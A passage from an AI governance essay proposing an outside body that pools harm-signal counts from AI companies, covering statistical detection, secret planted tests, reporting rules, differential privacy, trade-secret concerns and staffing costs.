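An outside body that pooled counts from several companies could detect harms too small for any one company to notice. Suppose five companies each have about 100 conversations a day that fit the same case definition, with a standard deviation of 10. A new scam adds 20 a day at each company, which is two standard deviations and below the usual threshold of three. The pooled count is normally about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the extra 100 conversations are about 4.5 standard deviations.

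The body could also write the planted tests and keep them secret from the companies, so that no company could tune its system to pass. At present, a company that publishes its failures may look more dangerous than one that stays silent. Requiring every company to report would remove much of this unfair penalty.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with compulsory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of less serious ones. They warn that broad or vague reporting requirements could overwhelm the system with poor reports. Their proposal concerns adverse events, but the same division would work for signals. Companies could be required to send weekly counts for a short list of definitions, and could choose whether to send unexplained clusters.

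The privacy objection is serious if the body receives conversations, because they could then leak from the body as well as from the companies. Counts are much safer to share. With differential privacy at ε = 1 per conversation, the noise in the combined count of five companies would have a standard deviation of about three, which is small compared with the ordinary variation of 22. Unexplained clusters carry more risk, so companies should send only descriptions of them unless the body has a legal power to ask for more.

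Companies will also object that the data reveal trade secrets, since raw counts could show how many customers a company has and what they use its product for. A company could instead report how far each count is above or below its baseline. The body could still combine these figures, but it could not estimate how many people were affected. It would be better to let the body see the full counts in confidence and publish only totals, much as health departments see more than the public does.

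The cost depends on how much the body checks for itself. If ten companies each sent five signals a day and each signal took 100 minutes to review, the work would require about ten people, who would cost $2 million a year at $200,000 each. Placing six people inside each of the ten companies, as METR has done at Anthropic, would require 60 people and cost $12 million a year. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had received $4 billion from Amazon alone.
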